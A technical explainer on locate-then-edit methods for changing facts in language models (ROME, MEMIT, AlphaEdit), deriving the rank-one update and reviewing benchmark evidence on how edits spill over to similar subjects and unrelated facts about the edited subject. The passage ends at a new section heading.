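# How factual edits to language models spread to similar subjects and to other facts about the same subject

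## How does a rank-one edit change a fact?

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive, so it would be useful to replace one fact and leave the rest alone. Locate-then-edit methods try to do this by finding the weights that seem to hold the fact and rewriting them with a formula. The standard examples are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT, which can insert thousands together. Both usually get the model to produce the new answer, but they also change some answers that nobody meant to change, which researchers call bleed-over.

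The editing methods represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Researchers test for the fact by giving the model a prompt that states the subject and relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and measuring the probability of "Paris" as the next word. An edit replaces o with a new object, o*, and keeps the subject and relation. Researchers often choose a false o*, such as Rome, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. If the model gives that answer after the edit, the edit is the likely cause.

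### Where in the model the edit goes

A language model of the transformer type splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which ROME's designers did most of their experiments. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two vectors to it:

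h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here a is the output of attention, which brings in information only from the same token and earlier ones. The term m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token position separately. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

In an MLP layer, one matrix expands the hidden state into a wider vector, a nonlinear function acts on that vector, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the hidden state. ROME changes only the second matrix, W, of a single layer. The wide vector that enters W is called the key, k, and the output, Wk, is called the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. Because W acts linearly on k, linear algebra is enough to work out what change to W will turn one output into another.

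Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an experiment called causal tracing to choose where to make the edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts under three conditions. In the clean run, they recorded all the hidden states. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.47%. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value, and used the recovery in probability to measure how much that state mattered. In the middle layers, the last token of the subject's name mattered most. Restoring its hidden state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. The MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. Restoring the outputs of several consecutive MLP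 layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The last token of the name should matter because tokens draw only on what precedes them, which makes it the earliest position at which the whole name is available. GPT-2 XL splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", so that position is "le". Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model turn a vector that identifies the subject into a vector of its properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. Their traces contain exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows", and the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", where "Electric" hardly mattered. ROME takes its key from the last token in such cases too.

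Causal tracing gives only weak support for the choice of layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits, across several editing methods and several versions of the editing problem, and found that tracing only very weakly predicts where edits succeed. More direct evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who ran ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalisation to reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, the layer they chose. Whether the old fact was ever stored at that layer makes little difference to the question of side effects, because the formula changes the matrix in the same way regardless.

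### A matrix as an associative memory

The formula comes from an old model of memory. In 1972 two researchers independently described networks that store pairs of patterns in a single matrix of connection strengths. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, let each connection change in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote the same idea as a sum over stored pairs, each made of a key q and a datum x:

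M = c Σ xqᵀ

where c is a constant. To recall the datum that belongs to a key qᵣ, one multiplies the matrix by that key:

Mqᵣ = c‖qᵣ‖² xᵣ + c Σ (qₚᵀqᵣ) xₚ, summing over all other pairs p

The first part is the right answer, up to scale. The sum also includes every other stored datum, weighted by the overlap between its key and the key in use. If the keys are all at right angles, the overlaps are zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise the data mix, which Kohonen called crosstalk.

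A later version chooses the matrix by least squares, which removes the crosstalk as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. Kohonen (1973) called this a rather mild condition when the pairs do not outnumber the entries of a key. Let the columns of K be all the keys that the layer has learned, and the columns of V the matching values. ROME adopts the least-squares version by assuming that training has left W at the point where WK ≈ V with the smallest total squared error, which is equivalent to WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. WK only approximates V because a language model processes far more names and contexts than a key has entries, so its keys cannot all be linearly independent. The assumption is also only a model of the layer, since training minimises errors in predicting the next token rather than fitting W to a given list of keys and values.

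### ROME's three steps

ROME starts by computing a key k* for the subject. The hidden state at the last subject token depends somewhat on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues have the model generate short random prefixes, put the subject's name after each, and average the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. Their implementation notes specify twenty prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten tokens long. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

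The next step is to find a value v* that makes the model produce the new object. The weights stay fixed here. ROME substitutes a trial vector z for the MLP output at the subject's last token, lets the rest of the model run on the prompt p, and adjusts z by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

L(z) = −(1/N) Σ log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + D_KL( P_z[x | p′] ‖ P[x | p′] )

The first term is small when the model gives the new object o* a high probability after the prompt, whichever of the N random prefixes xⱼ comes before it. The second term, discussed below, penalises side effects. The z that minimises the objective becomes v*.

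Finally ROME writes the pair into the matrix. It looks for the new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old keys and values as closely as possible, subject to the hard condition Ŵk* = v*. Solving this constrained least-squares problem gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to find. Subtracting the old equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

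The numerator of Λ is the edit's residual δ, which is the new value minus the value that the matrix previously gave for that key. Adding δ to the old output changes the fact. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ works as a detector. Its product with an incoming key sets how much of the change that key receives, and the denominator scales the product so that k* receives exactly δ. The key covariance matrix C makes the detector less sensitive in directions that are common among ordinary keys.

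The true keys behind a pretrained layer are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and using every token, not only names. (Their estimate is an average, while the derivation uses a sum, but any constant factor in C cancels between the detector and the denominator.) C therefore keeps the total disturbance over ordinary text low, but the formula contains no list of particular facts to preserve.

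The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a column vector times a row vector. For every key entering the edited layer, whatever the text is about, the edit therefore adds some multiple of the same vector δ to the layer's output, though the multiple may be close to zero. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the weight change to identify the edited subject. Because the change is rank-one, its rows all point along (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and an attacker can compare candidate keys with that direction.

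The released code did not quite follow the formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt, k°, in others, so that the denominator became (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°. The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which can make the update enormous. Gupta and colleagues traced the occasional edits that wrecked the whole model to this mismatch, and using the averaged key throughout eliminated them. The correction also raised the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model prefers the true answer to the new one, from 75.8% to 80.6% in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but only from 75.8% to 76.4% in GPT-2 XL. Before any edit, Meng and colleagues measured this share at about 83% in GPT-J and 78% in GPT-2 XL. The programming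 error therefore seems to account for most of the drop in GPT-J, roughly 5 points out of 7, but only about a quarter of the much smaller drop in GPT-2 XL.

### What protects the other facts about the subject

ROME computes the key k* from texts that end with the subject's name, so k* depends only on the subject and is the same whether the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower's city, height or architect. The relation and the new object affect only v*, through the prompt p and the target o* used to search for it. When a later prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, even if it concerns a different fact, the last token of the name produces a key close to k* (not identical, since the preceding words differ), and the edited matrix returns something close to v*. This replaces the layer's entire former output at that token, so any other information about the subject in the old output survives only to the extent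 that the optimisation happened to preserve it.

ROME has one explicit safeguard here, the second term of L(z). It measures how far the trial vector shifts the model's predictions for the next word after the prompt p′, "{subject} is a", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the subject turns into a different sort of thing. For the Eiffel Tower, it favours vectors that still lead to "tower" or "landmark". It does not directly penalise a change in the tower's height or architect, because the next word after "The Eiffel Tower is a" seldom depends on either.

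The term's strength is hard to establish because published descriptions differ. The printed objective includes no scaling factor for it, but the same paper's appendix mentions a factor of 100. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, lists a factor of 0.0625 for ROME in GPT-J, 1,600 times smaller. MEMIT's own printed objective has no such term, yet *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the same 0.0625 among the settings for running MEMIT. Anyone who compares side effects between studies should check this number in the code.

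### MEMIT

MEMIT applies the same memory model to many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their residuals as the columns of R, its change to a layer is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text times a constant λ, typically 15,000. λ sets the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones, and Meng and colleagues found that raising it protects other facts better but makes the edits less reliable. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT fits the new facts, like the old ones, only in the least-squares sense. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between two solutions of one problem. The single-fact case supports this view, since MEMIT's formula then reduces to ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), with q = (C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, so it points in the same direction but falls somewhat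 short of the full residual. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at the top layer of the range, L. Then, from the bottom up, each layer l supplies a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining gap. MEMIT recomputes the keys after every step, because changing one layer alters the keys of the layers above it.

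### Two kinds of bleed-over

An edit can wrongly change facts about other subjects or other facts about the same subject, and the two need separate tests. Subject specificity is how well an edit leaves the same relation unchanged for other subjects. One record in CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test editors, changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also includes prompts about the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and other bodies in Ankara. If the edited model now ranks Glasgow above Ankara for the Red Crescent, the edit has spread to another subject. Meng and colleagues picked subjects that share the original answer because they expected the model's representations of them to be close to that of the edited subject, which would make them more susceptible to a linear edit.

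Relation specificity is how well an edit leaves unrelated facts about the edited subject unchanged. Facts that follow from the edit should change with it. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica, as the new fact implies. But an edit can also change unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game, and one of the texts that GPT-2 XL then generated described it as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The text treated the game as office software, even though the edit included a penalty for changing how the model continues "Sonic Drift 2 is a".

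## How often does an edit change answers about similar subjects?

On the standard test of subject specificity, a single ROME edit rarely changes answers about other subjects. The effect is much larger when the prompt also mentions the edited subject, and on some newer models it is larger after thousands of edits. The standard test detects only one kind of change, so its scores probably understate how far edits spread.

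### The neighbourhood test

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each with one false fact to insert. Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for each edited subject's neighbours, which are other subjects with the same true answer. They put the neighbours' names into prompt templates for the relation and sampled ten prompts per record. A prompt passes if the edited model gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts that pass.

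Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 78.1%, so it preferred the false object on more than a fifth of the prompts. After a ROME edit, the score was 75.4%, averaged over 7,500 records with one edit at a time. With ten prompts per record, that is a net loss of about one prompt for every four edits. In GPT-J, the score fell from 83.0% to 78.9% over 2,000 records, a net loss of about two prompts for every five edits. These are net figures because an edit can also switch the model's preference from the false object to the true one.

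These losses looked small in 2022 because the alternatives did much worse. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of one layer by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, left GPT-2 XL with a score of 40.4% and GPT-J with 10.3%. In effect, it taught the models to give the new answer for many subjects. Limiting how far each weight could move raised GPT-2 XL's score to 70.3%, but the new fact then carried over to only 48.7% of reworded prompts, compared with 96.4% for ROME. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After an edit with MEND, which uses a separately trained network to predict the weight change, GPT-2 XL also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After the ROME edit, it placed Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

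The pass rate doesn't count shifts too small to reverse the order of the two answers. Meng and colleagues also reported the average margin, P(o) − P(o*), on the same prompts. ROME reduced it from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 in GPT-J. The GPT-J margin shrank by more than a quarter, while the pass rate fell by about a twentieth of its original value.

### Why zsRE misses this damage

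Before CounterFact, researchers mostly tested editors on zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of factual questions. Its specificity test pairs each edit with one unrelated fact, drawn at random from the dataset, and checks whether the edited model answers correctly. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% both before and after ROME, and 23.2% after fine-tuning, which nearly halved its score on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues concluded that zsRE is not a sensitive measure of damage. Its test facts cover so many subjects that a randomly drawn fact is seldom about a subject similar to the edited one, where bleed-over is most likely.

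*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to compare the answers of unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with those in zsRE. The answers matched on only about 33% of the questions. On the rest, the model had no matching knowledge for an edit to destroy, yet it still scored 37.6%, almost as high as the 40.6% on questions where the answers matched. This happens because the usual scoring method feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next one. Given "Massachusetts", a model can often predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

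The zsRE score can rise even when the model's behaviour changes a great deal. After Liu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to the same model, the score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, but the model's most likely next token after the question stayed the same in only 43.6% of cases. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports a larger rise in Qwen2.5-3B, from 37.2% to 46.3%, with a different editor. Thousands of edits in the zsRE format probably teach the model to answer in the dataset's terse style, which would improve the score even if the edits also damaged some facts.

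### What happens when the prompt mentions the edited subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found a kind of bleed-over that CounterFact's prompts do not trigger. They used ROME on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to change the Louvre's location to Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". They called these intrusions "loud facts".

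CounterFact+ measures this effect by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" comes before "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model should still answer "French". The table gives the share of prompts on which the model prefers the true object. Constrained fine-tuning caps how much the weights can change.

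| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | None | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

ROME's score on GPT-2 XL falls from 76% on CounterFact to 14% on CounterFact+, but the unedited model's score also falls, from 78% to 52%, so the edit doesn't explain the whole drop. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the prompt, explains the rest. Comparing the edited and unedited models on the same prompts gives a fairer estimate of the edit's effect. ROME lowers GPT-2 XL's score by 38 points on CounterFact+ and 2 on CounterFact, and GPT-J's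 by 30 and 4. MEMIT, used here for one edit at a time, does less damage than ROME but still lowers both models' scores by 20 points or more when the statement comes first. Constrained fine-tuning does the least damage on CounterFact+, although it ranked worst or joint worst on CounterFact.

The same researchers introduced a second measure to catch changes in words other than the two competing answers. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, P*:

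D = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) ), summing over every token w in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero if the edit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and it rises if "Vatican" becomes much more likely, a change that comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" would miss. It also deals with most of the recency problem, since the edited and unedited models see the same prompt. In GPT-2 XL, adding the edited statement to the prompt multiplied the average divergence by about 22 for ROME and 31 for MEMIT, but only by 1.3 for constrained fine-tuning.

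The published values are too small to be the sum in the formula, though. For ROME on GPT-2 XL with the statement in front, the average is 0.000033. With a divergence that small, a token's probability would change by less than half a percentage point on average, but the same study reports that editing lowered the average margin between the true and the new object by 46 points. The code probably divided the sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens. That would preserve the ratios between methods, but the numbers would not be directly comparable with KL divergences from other studies.

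Other evaluations have since adopted the idea. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) calls it the "Distract Neighbor" test and gives an example in which a false statement that Windows 11 is a Google product precedes a question about who developed Office 365. The test does not isolate spread between similar subjects, because the prompt contains the edited subject itself. That subject's key retrieves the whole new value, and later tokens can draw on the value through attention. "Rome" can therefore appear in an answer about Obama even if Obama and the Louvre do not have similar keys.

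### Scores on newer models

Recent studies usually insert thousands of facts into one model and run all the neighbourhood prompts at the end. Edits from other records can then also change a neighbour's answer, so these scores are not comparable with ROME's 2022 figures. Most of the results below come from MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. They include the baseline runs from *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own method. Each row gives scores after 2,000 CounterFact edits. "Reworded" is the share of reworded prompts on which the model prefers the new object.

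| Model | Editor | Study | Reworded | Neighbourhood score before | Neighbourhood score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | Yu and colleagues | 92.9% | not given | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | Yu and colleagues | 69.6% | not given | 88.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | Liu and colleagues | 77.2% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
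| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | Liu and colleagues | 80.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 90.9% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 88.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | Yu and colleagues | 95.8% | not given | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | Yu and colleagues | 92.5% | not given | 83.6% |

AlphaEdit lowered Llama-3-8B's score by about 20 points when Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits in 20 successive batches of 100. It lowered the score of the instruction-tuned version by only 2 points when Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits at once. Successive batches may do more harm because each one starts from weights that earlier batches have already changed, but the studies also used different versions of the model, so the cause is unclear.

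In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the edits that carried over best to reworded prompts also damaged neighbours most, possibly because a stronger or less selective edit reaches both the varied keys that one subject produces in different contexts and the keys of other subjects. This trade-off did not appear in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, edits by both methods carried over to more than 92% of reworded prompts and still left the neighbourhood score at about 83%. AlphaEdit lowered the score by only 4 points in Qwen2.5-3B. Subjects may have better-separated keys in the Qwen models, but these studies did not compare the keys, and other differences between the models could also explain this.

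A neighbourhood score means little unless the edits also worked. Yu and colleagues measured a neighbourhood score of 88.0% for ROME on Llama-3-8B, about as good as MEMIT's, but only 9.6% of ROME's 2,000 edits had succeeded. A model that chose at random between the true object and the new one would score about 50%. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the true object on 49.5% of neighbourhood prompts and the new object on 49.0% of the edit prompts. This looks more like a general breakdown than particular facts spreading to similar subjects.

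### Which neighbours the test leaves out

Meng and colleagues assumed that subjects with the same answer would have similar representations, but they did not measure the keys when choosing neighbours, and the keys may be quite different. For example, Danielle Darrieux, a film actress, and Montesquieu, an eighteenth-century philosopher, have little in common beyond their native language.

Requiring neighbours to share an answer also excludes some subjects that might be at greater risk. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, every neighbour must be in Paris, so Tokyo Tower and Blackpool Tower are left out. Both names also end in "Tower", and ROME takes its key from the end of the name. If a common last word makes keys more similar, CounterFact will often omit the subjects whose answers an edit damages most.

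An average score doesn't show how the damage is distributed among neighbours. ROME's loss of 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL could mean that every neighbour runs a small risk, or that about one neighbour in 37 has a key very close to the edited one and nearly always fails, while the rest are safe. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure the overlap between keys and report the damage at each level of overlap.

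According to the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), the designers of an editor called SERAC had earlier looked for close cases directly by selecting difficult test questions from zsRE that were similar in meaning to the edited question. But they measured similarity with a separate text-embedding model, and questions that are close in that model may not produce similar keys in the layer that an editor changes.

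### Changes that a two-answer comparison misses

The neighbourhood score checks only whether the true object is more likely than o*, so a prompt can pass even if the edit makes a third answer the most likely one. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether the most likely next token was the same before and after editing. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 MEMIT edits, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most likely next token stayed the same on just 76.8% of the prompts.

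They also varied λ, the weight MEMIT gives to old memories, from 0.01 to 100 times its usual value. The two-answer score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while agreement on the top token ranged from 74.1% with the weakest protection to 95.4% with the strongest. The standard score therefore barely changes with the setting meant to limit side effects. It is also nearly the same for MEMIT (87.7%) and AlphaEdit (87.2%) on this model, although the top token stayed the same less often after AlphaEdit (71.2%).

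An answer can still be correct when its top token changes. The model may have switched to another correct phrasing, or to a word such as "the" that comes before the same answer. Top-token agreement therefore counts some harmless changes, while the two-answer score misses many changes. MEMIT changed the top token on 23% of prompts, but the share of answers that became false could be well below that.

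Longer outputs reveal changes that neither measure can detect. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) took 75 sentences in which a model had placed the Louvre in Paris, edited the museum's location with MEMIT, and generated the sentences that the edited model would have produced instead. The new sentences were broadly similar in meaning, but they also differed in parts unrelated to the location. All of them mention the Louvre, so they do not show how far the change spreads to text that doesn't.

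Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for changes across a much wider range of prompts. They applied ten ROME edits, one after another, to Llama-3-8B. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan. The original and edited models then responded to thousands of prompts, including openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs. For each group of related prompts, one language model read samples of both models' responses and described how they differed. A second language model used that description to judge whether the original or edited model had written other responses, which the first language model had not seen. The researchers kept a description only if the second language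 model did significantly better than chance when using it.

On the Wikipedia openings, an average of 37 out of 50 descriptions passed. The edited model often strayed from the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. According to one description, the original model mostly presented people as entertainers, while the edited model presented them as political figures, often with Soviet or Albanian connections. Conventional tests gave little sign of this. The edits averaged 80.3% on a standard check of similar subjects, with a perfect score for five of the ten, and results on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the model's attitudes hardly changed.

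Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to edits such as the one about Tirana, but they did not repeat the experiment without that edit. None of the ten edits mentioned Belarus, and making ten ROME edits in a row may have damaged the model more generally. The differences were also moderate. The descriptions that passed on the Wikipedia openings scored 0.71 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers used other language models as the judge, only about half as many descriptions passed across all the prompt sets.

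The content of the drift is still informative, because Tirana and Tajikistan were new answers, not edited subjects, and the prompts had no particular connection with Seyler or Naseem. An edit's residual favours the new answer, so if unrelated subjects received even a small share of it, we would expect Albanian themes in answers about them.

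## How often does an edit change other facts about the same subject?

Marco Reus is a German footballer who played for Borussia Dortmund. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that after ROME edited a model to say he was a citizen of Britain, the model also gave British answers about his wife and his club, naming Manchester United as the club. In another of their examples, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to say that Lionel Messi was a native speaker of Chinese. The model completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "FC Barcelona" before the edit and "Shanghai Shenhua" after it.

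Edits often change other facts about the same subject. On most tests of unrelated facts about the edited subject, a single ROME edit changes at least half of the model's answers, although some recent benchmarks report fewer changes.

### Which changes ought to follow from an edit?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change its country to Italy, so a test for unintended changes has to exclude facts that follow from the edit.

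Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that tests both whether an edit changes the facts it should and whether it leaves other facts alone. Four of its six criteria check whether the model updates facts that follow from the edit. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should include that sibling when asked about "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records", which Prince founded. The other two criteria check facts that should stay the same. Preservation applies to relations that can have several objects, so the model should still know that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister after the same edit. Relation specificity checks the subject's other relations.

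Cohen and colleagues separated the two groups with handwritten lists that give, for each of 54 relations, the other relations that depend on it. Changing a person's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The relation-specificity test uses only relations that are not on the edited relation's list. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement, and the paper does not draw it consistently. In its example of relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling, but one of its logical rules infers a person's mother from the mother of a sibling.

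The connection is looser in the Messi example. Someone who knew only that a footballer's native language was Chinese might reasonably guess that he played in China, so "Shanghai Shenhua" fits the inserted fact. But the edit doesn't imply that club, and the model already had an answer to the question. In all the tests below, the club would count as a fact that should not change.

RippleEdits includes only edits that succeeded and only questions that the model answered correctly beforehand, so an unedited model would score 100%. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and an answer passes if it contains the correct name or an alias. Relation specificity measures how often the model still gives the right answer about facts that the edit should not change. On GPT-2 XL, it averaged 37.6% after ROME, 39.1% after MEMIT and 34.4% after MEND across sets of recent, random and popular facts, so the edited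 models lost about six in ten of these facts. They also missed most of the logical consequences of the edits. ROME scored 26.5% on these.

Preservation is harder to judge because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits, and the filtering removes some of them. MEMIT's preservation score on GPT-2 XL was 20% for random facts and 100% for popular ones, a gap probably due to how few questions remained.

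Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. Averaged over all six criteria, this method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 29 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Models can evidently apply a new fact more selectively than they do after a ROME edit.

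Finally, they read 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. In 45% of the LLaMA failures, the output was a non-answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in another 34.5% it was a wrong object or unrelated text. The sample mixes all six criteria, so it doesn't give rates for unrelated facts alone, but it suggests that an edit can remove an old answer without putting the new object in its place.

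### A test against the model's own answers

CounterFact doesn't test other facts about the edited subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues added prompts that do, and called the score R-Specificity. According to an extended version of *Relation Also Knows* (2024), they sorted the subjects into people, locations, organisations and products, then hand-wrote several prompts for each category, using relations that never occur in CounterFact. The reference answer is whatever the unedited model ranks first. A prompt passes if the edited model still gives that answer a higher probability than it gives the inserted object. An unedited model therefore scores 100%, even if some of its answers are false.

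The table shows their results for single edits. "Reworded" and "Other subjects" are the usual CounterFact scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that optimises the attention and MLP outputs together but uses only the MLP part to update the weights. Here it edits one layer.

| Model | Editor | Edit succeeds | Reworded | Other subjects | Same subject (R-Specificity) |
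|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 21.0% | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.2% | 47.8% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 62.3% | 53.1% | 51.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | PMET | 99.2% | 94.3% | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-J | None | 13.7% | 15.3% | 83.7% | 100% |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.4% | 80.1% | 89.1% |
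| GPT-J | MEND | 96.8% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | PMET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 79.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 13.8% | 16.1% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | Constrained fine-tuning | 24.2% | 17.0% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 99.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |

ROME scored 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, so the edited model ranked the inserted object above its former first choice on 59% of the unrelated prompts. MEMIT scored somewhat better, at 61.3%, in a separate run on 1,000 records, but its edits carried over to fewer reworded prompts (79.5%).

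Like the neighbourhood score, R-Specificity does not detect changes to a third answer, so these figures probably understate the damage. The prompt about Messi's club would pass even if the model's top answer became "Shanghai Shenhua", as long as "FC Barcelona" remained more likely than "Chinese", the object that the edit inserted.

Constrained fine-tuning and MEND score much higher in the last column, but an editor that did nothing would score 100% there. Fine-tuning's 99.7% on Llama-2 is close to that case. Only 24.2% of its edits succeeded, and the unedited model already preferred the new object on 13.8% of prompts. On the two GPT models its edits did succeed, but they carried over to fewer than half of the reworded prompts. MEND's edits carried over only slightly more often and badly damaged facts about other subjects. On GPT-J it kept 99.2% of the facts about the edited subject but lowered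 the neighbourhood score from 83.7% to 53.8%, the reverse of ROME's pattern. It seems to have tied the new answer more to the relation than to the subject.

MEND's lead over ROME was smaller or absent in other studies. In RippleEdits, MEND preserved slightly fewer unrelated facts than ROME. In a test on GPT-J described below, MEND scored 24.5%, ahead of ROME's 11.9% but far below 99.2%. Its edits carried over to 92.3% of reworded prompts in that test, so the two research groups probably used differently trained versions of MEND.

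### A test against true answers

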